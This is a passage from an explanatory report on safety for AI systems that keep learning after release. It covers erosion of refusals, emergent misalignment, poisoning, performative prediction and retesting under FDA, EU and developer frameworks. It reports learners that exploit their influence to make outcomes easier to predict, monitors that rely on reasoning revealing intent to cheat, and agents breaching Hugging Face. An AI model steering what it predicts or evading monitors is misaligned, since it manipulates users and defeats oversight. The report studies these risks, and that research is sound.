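Local learning rules would probably erode safety training too. This erosion requires only that refusals and ordinary answers share some weights, and that the new data contain no harmful requests. The delta rule is local, and it made the single unit unsafe. Letting activity settle before the weights change, as in predictive coding, would probably not help much, because it protects only what is in the current example and harmless data contain no refusals. Safety training could erode at a quite different speed, though. Guo and colleagues traced the loss mainly to the last layers of their models, and a local rule might spread its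 changes differently across layers.

Some of the remedies look harder to transfer to local learning rules than the problem does. *SafeAnchor* uses gradients from the whole model to find which combinations of weights matter for safety. A single connection has no access to that information. It could store its own importance, as in elastic weight consolidation, but elastic weight consolidation was among the weaker defences in the same test.

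It is less certain whether local rules would cause emergent misalignment. In the persona experiment, removing the same directions from the weight gradient instead of the activity had almost no effect on misalignment, which stayed at 26.6%. This suggests that the features a model already has matter more than the exact path of the updates. If so, a local rule that fine-tuned an existing language model might cause the same problem, though a network trained by local rules from the start might not have such features. CLAPP could also behave differently, because an error in the output code would never reach its earlier layers.

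The findings on memory and tools apply regardless of the learning rule, since the weights in those experiments never changed. The findings on poisoning should apply to local rules too, because a local rule provides no better way to tell who supplied an example or why. If the rule updates the weights immediately, there is less opportunity to inspect the data first.

Researchers could test the uncertain cases directly by fine-tuning one copy of a safety-trained model with backpropagation and another with predictive coding until both had improved equally on the new task, then comparing the copies' refusals and answers to unrelated questions. Emergent misalignment has appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, which is still about 15 times as many as in the 128-layer predictive coding networks of Innocenti and colleagues.

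## Can a predictor that keeps learning shape what it predicts?

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts if people act on it. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant more interest, and the larger payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such forecasts performative and studies what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on data that its forecasts have influenced.

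Suppose the outcome is always 10 plus half the forecast. If the model first forecasts 0, the outcome is 10. After retraining, the model forecasts 10 and the outcome is 15. The next forecasts are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, approaching 20. A forecast of 20 is exactly right, so further retraining doesn't change it. But the forecast itself causes half of that outcome. Nobody wanted an outcome of 20, and the developer would see from the records only that the model's error had shrunk from 10 to almost nothing.

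A system that learns after every outcome eventually reaches the same forecast. With a step size of 0.1, the delta rule moves the forecast from 0 to 1, then to 1.95, and eventually to 20. This kind of drift therefore doesn't depend on whether the learning rule is local.

### When retraining settles

In the example, the distance to 20 halves in every round because raising the forecast by 1 raises the outcome by only 0.5. If the outcome were 10 plus one and a half times the forecast, the forecasts would be 0, 10, 25, 47.5 and keep growing. If the outcome were 10 minus the forecast, the forecasts would alternate between 0 and 10.

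Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The loss must curve upwards everywhere by at least γ, and its slope must not change faster than β as the parameters or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the example, with half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each round. A similar result holds for small gradient steps, under a stricter condition.

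Retraining can fail to converge if any of these conditions fails. For example, if the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below a half and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable forecast exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) addresses such cases by seeking stable mixtures of models. A system that chose at random between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 would be nearly stable. Half the outcomes would be 1 and half would be 0, and the best single forecast for those outcomes would reduce the average squared error by only about 0.01.

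Language models can influence their own training data too, because their output ends up in the text developers collect. A survey of later work, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), reports that retraining still converges if the amount of generated data is small enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects its results on retraining language models to concerns about model collapse, in which repeated training on generated text can make rarer kinds of text disappear from a model's output.

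### Drifting towards influence and selecting for it

Retraining fits the predictor to the latest outcomes without searching for forecasts that would make outcomes easier to predict. But a procedure that tries different forecasts and keeps the one with the best final score rewards forecasts for influencing outcomes this way, even if its designer wanted only accuracy.

Suppose the probability of an event is 0.6 plus 0.2 times the forecast, a case based on an example by Perdomo and colleagues. Repeated retraining settles on a forecast of 0.75, which equals the resulting probability and has an expected squared error of 0.188. A forecast of 0.83 raises the probability to only 0.77, so the forecast is further from the probability. Its expected squared error is still lower, at 0.183, because it moves the event closer to certainty, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

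*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a more worrying example, in which a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's formula for how the forecast affects the chance of a run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate once published. Retraining would eventually move any forecast below 60% to 10%, and any forecast above 60% to 90%. But if the system chose the forecast with the lowest expected squared error, it would forecast a 100% chance of a run. This would make a run about 95% likely and give an expected squared error of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the accurate forecast of 10%.

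When a forecast cannot affect the outcome, a forecaster scored by squared error does best by reporting the true probability. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with this property can reward inaccurate forecasts when forecasts do affect outcomes. If an event has two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a rule can be designed to make the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired. No rule can do this in general for events with more than two outcomes.

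### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when learning algorithms start to exploit their influence over what they predict. A news recommender that is supposed to predict clicks can improve by predicting better, or by changing its audience until the clicks are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change the audience hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist.

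In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them stops the other from varying at the next step, which lowers the later loss. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never did this, because each update used only the current loss. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the learners often did predict more than 0.5. Copies that happened to do so had easier numbers to predict afterwards, so they scored better and were copied more often.

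Another test offered a choice between two actions. One gained half a point immediately but lost a full point at the next step, and the other had no effect on the score. The learners were meant to consider only the immediate reward and so take the half point. REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely, almost always took it. Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate, gave up the half point 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because Q-learning usually repeats its last action, its estimates mixed up the effects of the present action with those of the previous one.

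Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed users' interests and determined who kept using the service. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that stronger learners are more likely to exploit their influence. The researchers built the changes in users into the simulation, so the experiment shows how a training method can amplify such effects but not how large they are on real platforms.

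One remedy was to rotate the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that none of them benefited from changes it had made. This worked in the small tests but not in the recommender.

A company can unintentionally create similar selection pressure. If it compares versions of a model on live users, as Cursor has done, and keeps the best performer, it may favour the version that changed its users the most. This could happen even if every version learned by plain gradient descent.

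### Guessing data that are already fixed

Steven Byrnes, who argues that brain-like systems will have to keep learning, suggested in 2021 that developers could remove the incentive by carefully choosing what a system has to guess. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he distinguishes forecasting future events from what he calls postdiction, which is guessing data that are already fixed.

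Most of what people call predictive learning is postdiction in this sense. The language model GPT-3 learned by guessing the next word in texts that people had probably written years earlier. Someone who opens a package expecting a book and finds a screwdriver corrects an expectation about light that has already reached the eye. In both cases the guess cannot change the answer, so training does not reward guesses for influencing the world.

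Learning from a true forecast is different. Suppose a passenger boards a train at 8:00 and predicts that it will arrive before 9:00, but it arrives at 9:15. To learn from the forecast, the passenger would have to go back to what they knew at 8:00 and work out what they should have concluded from it. Byrnes thinks people rarely do this well. If a developer trains a machine this way, the forecast has time to affect the event before anyone scores it, so training can reward forecasts that make themselves come true. Byrnes cites Abram Demski's *Parable of the Predict-O-Matic* as an example of a predictor that could learn to manipulate the world as well as understand it.

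Some local rules fall between these cases. In CLAPP and in O'Reilly's circuit, the outcome arrives a moment after the prediction, so it isn't quite fixed when the prediction forms. The prediction has little time to influence the outcome, but a robot that moves its own camera might still affect the next image.

Postdiction also doesn't prevent drift. In the example at the start, every outcome was already fixed when the developer retrained the model, yet the forecasts still moved to 20. Byrnes describes a similar problem with share prices. A system learns by guessing price data that have just arrived, while people secretly watch its guesses. When it repeatedly predicts a rise, they conclude that the share is cheap and buy it, which pushes the price up. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting against shares. Predicted rises therefore come true more often than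 predicted falls, and the system gradually stops predicting falls.

Byrnes suggests three ways to avoid this:

- Leave the system alone while it learns, then turn learning off permanently before studying what it knows.
- Look at its predictions, but don't act on them in any way that could affect its later data.
- Tell the system what people have seen, so that it can learn that the price rose because they read its prediction and bought the share.

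For a product that learns in use, the first remedy is impossible and the second would remove most of its value. The third is more practical, but Byrnes acknowledges that the system could still make mistakes, especially early in training. Knowing its own influence doesn't determine which forecast the system should publish. In the bank example, a system that understood its readers perfectly would still have three accurate forecasts to choose from.

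### Why backpropagation might be safer than trial and error

Byrnes also argues that predictors should learn by backpropagation or a similar method, not by trial and error, because backpropagation gives credit only to the calculation that the programmer intended.

Suppose the intended loss is (w − 1)², but running the model with a weight w near 3 causes a memory fault that makes the computer record a loss of 0. At w = 3, backpropagation still calculates the slope of the intended formula, which is 4, and moves the weight back towards 1. Trial and error uses the recorded losses, so it keeps the weight at 3. Byrnes's example is row hammer, a real fault in which repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can flip bits in a neighbouring row. He concedes that such a fault could also corrupt the gradient calculation, but he doesn't expect backpropagation to train the model to exploit it reliably.

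The same reasoning applies to influence over people. In the example with the event, gradient descent treats each outcome as a fixed number and settles at 0.75. Comparing final scores leads to 0.83, because the scores include the forecast's effect on the event. Krueger and colleagues' experiments with population-based training fit this argument well. REINFORCE complicates it, because it also learns by trial and error but almost always behaved as intended. It counted only the immediate reward, and the benefit of influence arrived one step later. Whether a predictor learns to use its influence seems to depend on whether the score used for learning includes the effects of earlier outputs.

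A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that a dangerous model could arise even if training never rewarded influence, because the simplest model that fits the data might be one that plans for effects in the real world. Byrnes replied that predicting fixed data doesn't require such planning, so a model without it should be simpler. The commenter suspected that planning would come from the same abilities that good prediction needs. Neither had experimental evidence, and Byrnes called his own main premise a "low-confidence hunch". He sees the main danger in the goals of the larger system that would use the predictor to choose actions.

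### Where local rules might fall

There are arguments but no experiments on whether local rules share the protection that Byrnes attributes to backpropagation. Krueger and colleagues did not test predictive coding, CLAPP or any similar rule, although their tests are small enough to run easily on such rules.

An error-reducing rule may, like gradient descent, ignore the effect of a forecast on the outcome. The delta rule, for instance, would also settle at 0.75 in the example with the event. Predictive coding holds the output at the observed outcome while the network settles, and its formula has no term for the forecast's effect on that outcome.

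A match-rewarding rule strengthens a connection whenever the predicted event follows, whatever caused the event, so it may reinforce a prediction that helps to cause the event. Suppose an event follows a cue only 5% of the time. With temporal memory's gain of 0.1 and penalty of 0.01, the connection loses an average of 0.0045 per cue and the prediction disappears. But if people act on the prediction and raise the frequency to 20%, the connection gains an average of 0.012 per cue and grows to its maximum. An error-reducing rule would also adapt to the higher frequency, but its forecast would settle at about 20%. Rules that vary activity at random and broadcast a reward for success are even closer to trial and error, and could strengthen any activity that helped to bring about a match, including activity that moved a robot's arm.

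Error-reducing rules also have weaknesses. Q-learning adjusts its estimates in proportion to an error too, but it failed Krueger and colleagues' test because it used those estimates to choose actions. CLAPP has to prevent a collapse that occurs because the formula includes the unit's influence on its own target, and the rule uses that influence to reduce the error. The protection therefore covers only influence that the formula leaves out, and it disappears if a developer later selects among trained systems by their results in use.

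### A guarantee for a predictor trained on fixed data

Yoshua Bengio, co-inventor of equilibrium propagation, and his colleagues published a theoretical result on when training is likely to produce a safe predictor (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describes a system that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given a fixed dataset. The dataset separates direct observations from records that somebody made a claim, which should encourage the predictor to explain what people write rather than imitate it. A guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor estimates is too likely to cause harm.

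They define a predictor as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set limit. Their main result is:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, the paper groups randomly initialised predictors by their loss and takes the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. These numbers are only illustrative, because the paper doesn't estimate C or R.

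The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety case depends on the arguments that R and C are both small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because they consider only harms that would require many coordinated errors, or very large ones, in the predictor's estimates of risk. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. They also assume that nobody has chosen the data or the starting beliefs to steer the system towards harm.

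A more formal version of the condition requires that swapping equally likely futures make no difference to training. One of their examples shows the condition's limits. A number moves left or right at random, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. A predictor that satisfied the condition could not steer the number towards a target on the right from every starting point, but it could still hold the number at the midpoint.

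The guarantee doesn't cover misuse, adversarial questions, interactions between predictors, or harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It compares the predictor with the best conclusions that can be drawn from its dataset, and those conclusions may miss a danger. The design is also incomplete because Bengio and colleagues state what the process for separating claims from observations must achieve but have not built it.

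Their approach to performative prediction resembles Byrnes's third remedy. The predictor learns to predict what would happen if the system published a given forecast. Separate software then looks for a forecast that would still be accurate after publication. If there are several, it chooses among them by explicit rules that people can inspect. In the bank example, the software could choose the forecast of 10%, and the predictor would have no incentive to influence that choice.

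The result does not cover a system that learns continuously in use. The dataset stays fixed throughout a training run, and the consequences of published answers cannot affect that run or the choice of which trained version to release. Developers may retrain periodically on a larger dataset that includes later observations, but the theorem applies to each run separately, so the forecasts could still drift from one run to the next. A local rule could meet the requirements if it learned from fixed data, because the requirements restrict the signals used in training and do not prescribe backpropagation. But if the same rule updated the weights after every published forecast, the effects of each forecast could enter the next update, and the guarantee excludes that feedback.

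## How can a system that changes after release be tested and regulated?

A safety test measures how one set of weights responds to one set of questions. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of risky requests on Monday and then learns from its users all week, that figure still describes the model on Friday only if something has limited how much its answers could change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that aviation avoids this problem because aircraft software stays frozen after certification.

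Small changes to the weights can cause large changes in behaviour, so it is risky for a developer to assume that a small update will have only a small effect. In the earlier example of a single unit that lost its refusals, the unit refused whenever its output was negative, and its output for a harmful request was −0.2. If every update raises that output by 0.01, the unit still refuses after 19 updates but answers after 21.

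Developers can also test the updating process instead of every updated model. If 300 trial updates all produce safe models, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of updates made in the same way are unsafe. This assumes that later updates resemble the trials. They won't if someone poisons the data, and they may not in ordinary use either, because each update starts from weights that earlier updates have changed. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists the safety of combined updates as an open problem.

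Test results can go out of date even when a model's weights are frozen. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends repeating evaluations of high-risk systems when the prompt templates or the user population change. *Context Scaling* (2026) adds that poisoned memories can spread errors from one session to the next while the weights stay the same. If the weights change too, the developer must also retest for the effects of that change, which may be very expensive.

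### The cost of retesting

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an update has raised the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 2%. Chance makes the measured rate vary, so a small test could easily miss the change. The number of answers needed from each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old rate and p₂ is the new one. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂. If the rate rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 answers.

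This much testing is practical for one shared model. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, it would take about 11,000 answers a day. But if 10,000 copies learn separately, one round of tests takes 23 million answers. The table shows how the number of answers needed depends on what the developer wants to detect.

| Purpose of the test | Answers per version | Answers for 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 23 million |
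| The same, if the old rate is already known precisely | 980 | 9.8 million |
| The same, with about one false alarm per 10,000 tests | 6,600 | 66 million |
| Detect a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 | 2.35 billion |

The third row matters because a 5% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms across 10,000 tests. Even if no copy had changed, the tests would flag about 500 copies, half of them for seeming worse. The tests would also miss a fifth of any copies whose harmful answers had doubled.

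Testing a sample of copies takes less work than testing all of them. If 1% of the copies have gone wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and testing the sample takes 690,000 answers. This could reveal that the updating process sometimes fails, but it would not identify the faulty copies among the 9,700 that nobody tested.

Tests can also miss slow drift. If each update raises the rate of harmful outputs by 0.1 percentage points, a test that compares each version with the previous one will usually not detect the change, yet ten updates will raise the rate from 1% to 2%. The developer should therefore also compare each version with the original.

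### Choosing how a system may change

The simplest way to keep tests meaningful is to collect updates into batches and test each batch before release, as Cursor does. Users then wait longer for improvements, so someone who corrects a mistake in the morning may see it again in the afternoon.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested such checks on upgrades to the components of embodied agents, which act through a body such as a robot's. The checks included shadow deployment, in which a new version runs alongside the old one without controlling anything. Over 15 runs, the checked system never activated an unsafe upgrade, while accepting every upgrade without checks gave an unsafe-activation rate of 60%. The checked system's success rate was about 5.5 percentage points lower, which could be due to chance (p = 0.094), though the paper treats it as a probable drawback of the checks. Because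 these were separate upgrades to components, the results provide little evidence about weights that change after every input.

A developer can also limit which weights may change. This reduces storage and can keep a separate safety classifier frozen, so that at least the classifier's weights stay as tested. But limiting which weights change doesn't limit behaviour to the same degree. Llama 3.1 lost many of its refusals when fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves all the original weights unchanged. Tighter limits would give more protection but leave the system less able to learn.

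A developer who saves a version of the system before each update can go back to it later. Saving 10,000 personal copies of a model with 27 billion weights takes 540 terabytes each time, unless the developer stores only the changes. Going back also discards anything useful the system has learned since the saved version, and it cannot undo a payment or recall an email.

Restoring earlier weights may not remove a fault caused by the system's notes. *Context Scaling* recommends saving versions of both memories and weights, with separately auditable records for restoring each. It also recommends tracing each harmful decision to the retrieved passage, tool output, memory, policy change or weight update that came before it. Without this tracing, the developer might restore an old version and then train it on the same bad data again.

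Monitoring a system in use can catch failures that the tests missed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring across most of the company's internal and external deployments of frontier models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also notes that a model is easier to monitor when its written reasoning reveals an intention to cheat. Further learning could change whether the reasoning reveals this, so the developer would have to retest the monitoring as well as the model.

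A monitor may stop a single dangerous action, but detecting a gradual change in behaviour takes many observations. If one request in 1,000 is risky, collecting 2,300 answers to risky requests takes 2.3 million requests. A shared model that receives 10 million requests a day would receive that many in under six hours, while a personal copy that receives 50 a day would need 126 years.

Shared learning is therefore much easier to test and monitor, even though it lets poisoned data affect more people. A reasonable compromise is to update shared weights in tested batches and keep personal information in notes that people can read and delete. The notes also need testing because they can weaken the model's refusals.

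### Weights that nobody can copy exactly

Most of these precautions assume that a developer can read the weights and copy them perfectly, which is true of digital memory. In analogue hardware, a weight may be a physical property of a component, such as how well it conducts electricity. Readings are noisy, components differ slightly, and their properties can drift. Such hardware could make local learning rules more efficient but would make the resulting systems harder to regulate.

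The refusing unit had weights of 0.6 and −0.8. If copying can change a weight by 15%, a copy might end up with 0.69 and −0.68. Its output for a harmful request would be 0.01 instead of −0.2, so it would answer a request that the original refused. A test of one chip therefore doesn't automatically apply to another, even when both are meant to hold the same weights.

Developers could still test each chip by asking it questions, since that doesn't require reading the weights. They could also keep a digital record of the training data and repeat the training after a failure, although a different chip might learn something slightly different from the same data. They would no longer have an exact saved version to return to, or a simple way to prove that the system in use is the one they tested.

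### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a device in advance. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) suggests that these plans may be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve over time. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

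A plan has three parts: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). For example, the maker of a program that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on scans from new hospitals. The plan could require each new version to find at least 95% of the tumours in a reserved set of scans. If a version found only 93%, the old one would stay in use.

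The plan has to be specific. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, advises companies to identify foreseeable updates, match them to testing and monitoring procedures, and make the updates exactly as planned. A change outside the plan may need a new submission, and the guidance includes a flowchart and six scenarios to help manufacturers decide whether one is needed.

This approach suits periodic retraining on a known type of data. It is harder to apply to a device that learns after every patient, because the manufacturer would have to repeat the validation after each update or justify doing it less often. It would be even harder to apply to a general chatbot, whose developer can't predict what users will teach it.

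### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment under Article 43(4) (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*). Under Recital 128 (in the European Commission's online edition of the Act), substantial modifications cover any change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, and any change in the system's intended purpose.

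If a system continues to learn after release, a change to it does not count as substantial when the provider determined the change at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This exemption covers changes to the system's performance as well as to the system itself. A company could therefore plan to retrain a hiring tool every month within stated limits on its accuracy and on differences between groups of applicants. If the tool drifted outside those limits, the exemption would no longer clearly apply. The company could detect this only by testing, so it would still have to pay for repeated tests.

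If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, Article 15 of the Act requires its provider to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. For example, if a bank's model were biased against one district and the bank raised interest rates there in response to its predictions, the higher rates could cause more defaults, which the model would then learn from. The provision appears to cover only part of performative prediction, because a forecast can influence its own outcome without being biased.

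None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026.

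### What frontier developers have promised

General-purpose language models are not automatically high-risk under the Act, so the developers' own safety frameworks matter more for them. OpenAI and Anthropic both specify when a new model needs a fresh assessment, based mostly on how capable the model has become.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model that the company plans to release externally. It also covers incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" and major changes in how people can use a model, such as allowing them to fine-tune it. But if OpenAI fine-tunes a model that it has already judged below the "High" capability threshold, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant capability increase.

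This has two weaknesses for a system that keeps learning. An unexpected increase in capability may go unnoticed without a test, and a model can become less safe without becoming more capable, as Llama 3.1 did under LoRA. The framework partly allows for this, because OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds evidence that they are not working, but someone still has to find that evidence.

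OpenAI has other rules that cover some changes after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must review the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities.

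Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also requires a separate analysis when the company releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If Anthropic updated a model every five hours, as Cursor does, it would release roughly 440 to 880 versions between reports. Each might be only slightly more capable than the one before, but these gains should eventually add up and trigger an analysis, though a gradual loss of refusals might not. The policy's rules on risk reports don't mention weights that change continuously.

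OpenAI's recent safety changes are even harder to apply to a model that keeps learning. Since its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. A model that learned while browsing the web for its users would be training with the live access OpenAI now tries to avoid. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If a product learned by reinforcement from its users, that run might never end, so the rule would need a schedule for repeating the documentation.

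*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that continual learning could undermine governance that focuses on individual models. A governance framework could limit how far a model may change between full tests. After each update, the developer would ask the model a fixed set of questions and count how many answers differed in substance from those of the last fully tested version. If more than, say, 2% differed, learning would stop until the model passed the full tests again. This check would take little enough effort to run often, but it would miss changes on subjects outside the fixed set, including hidden triggers like those Betley and colleagues planted.
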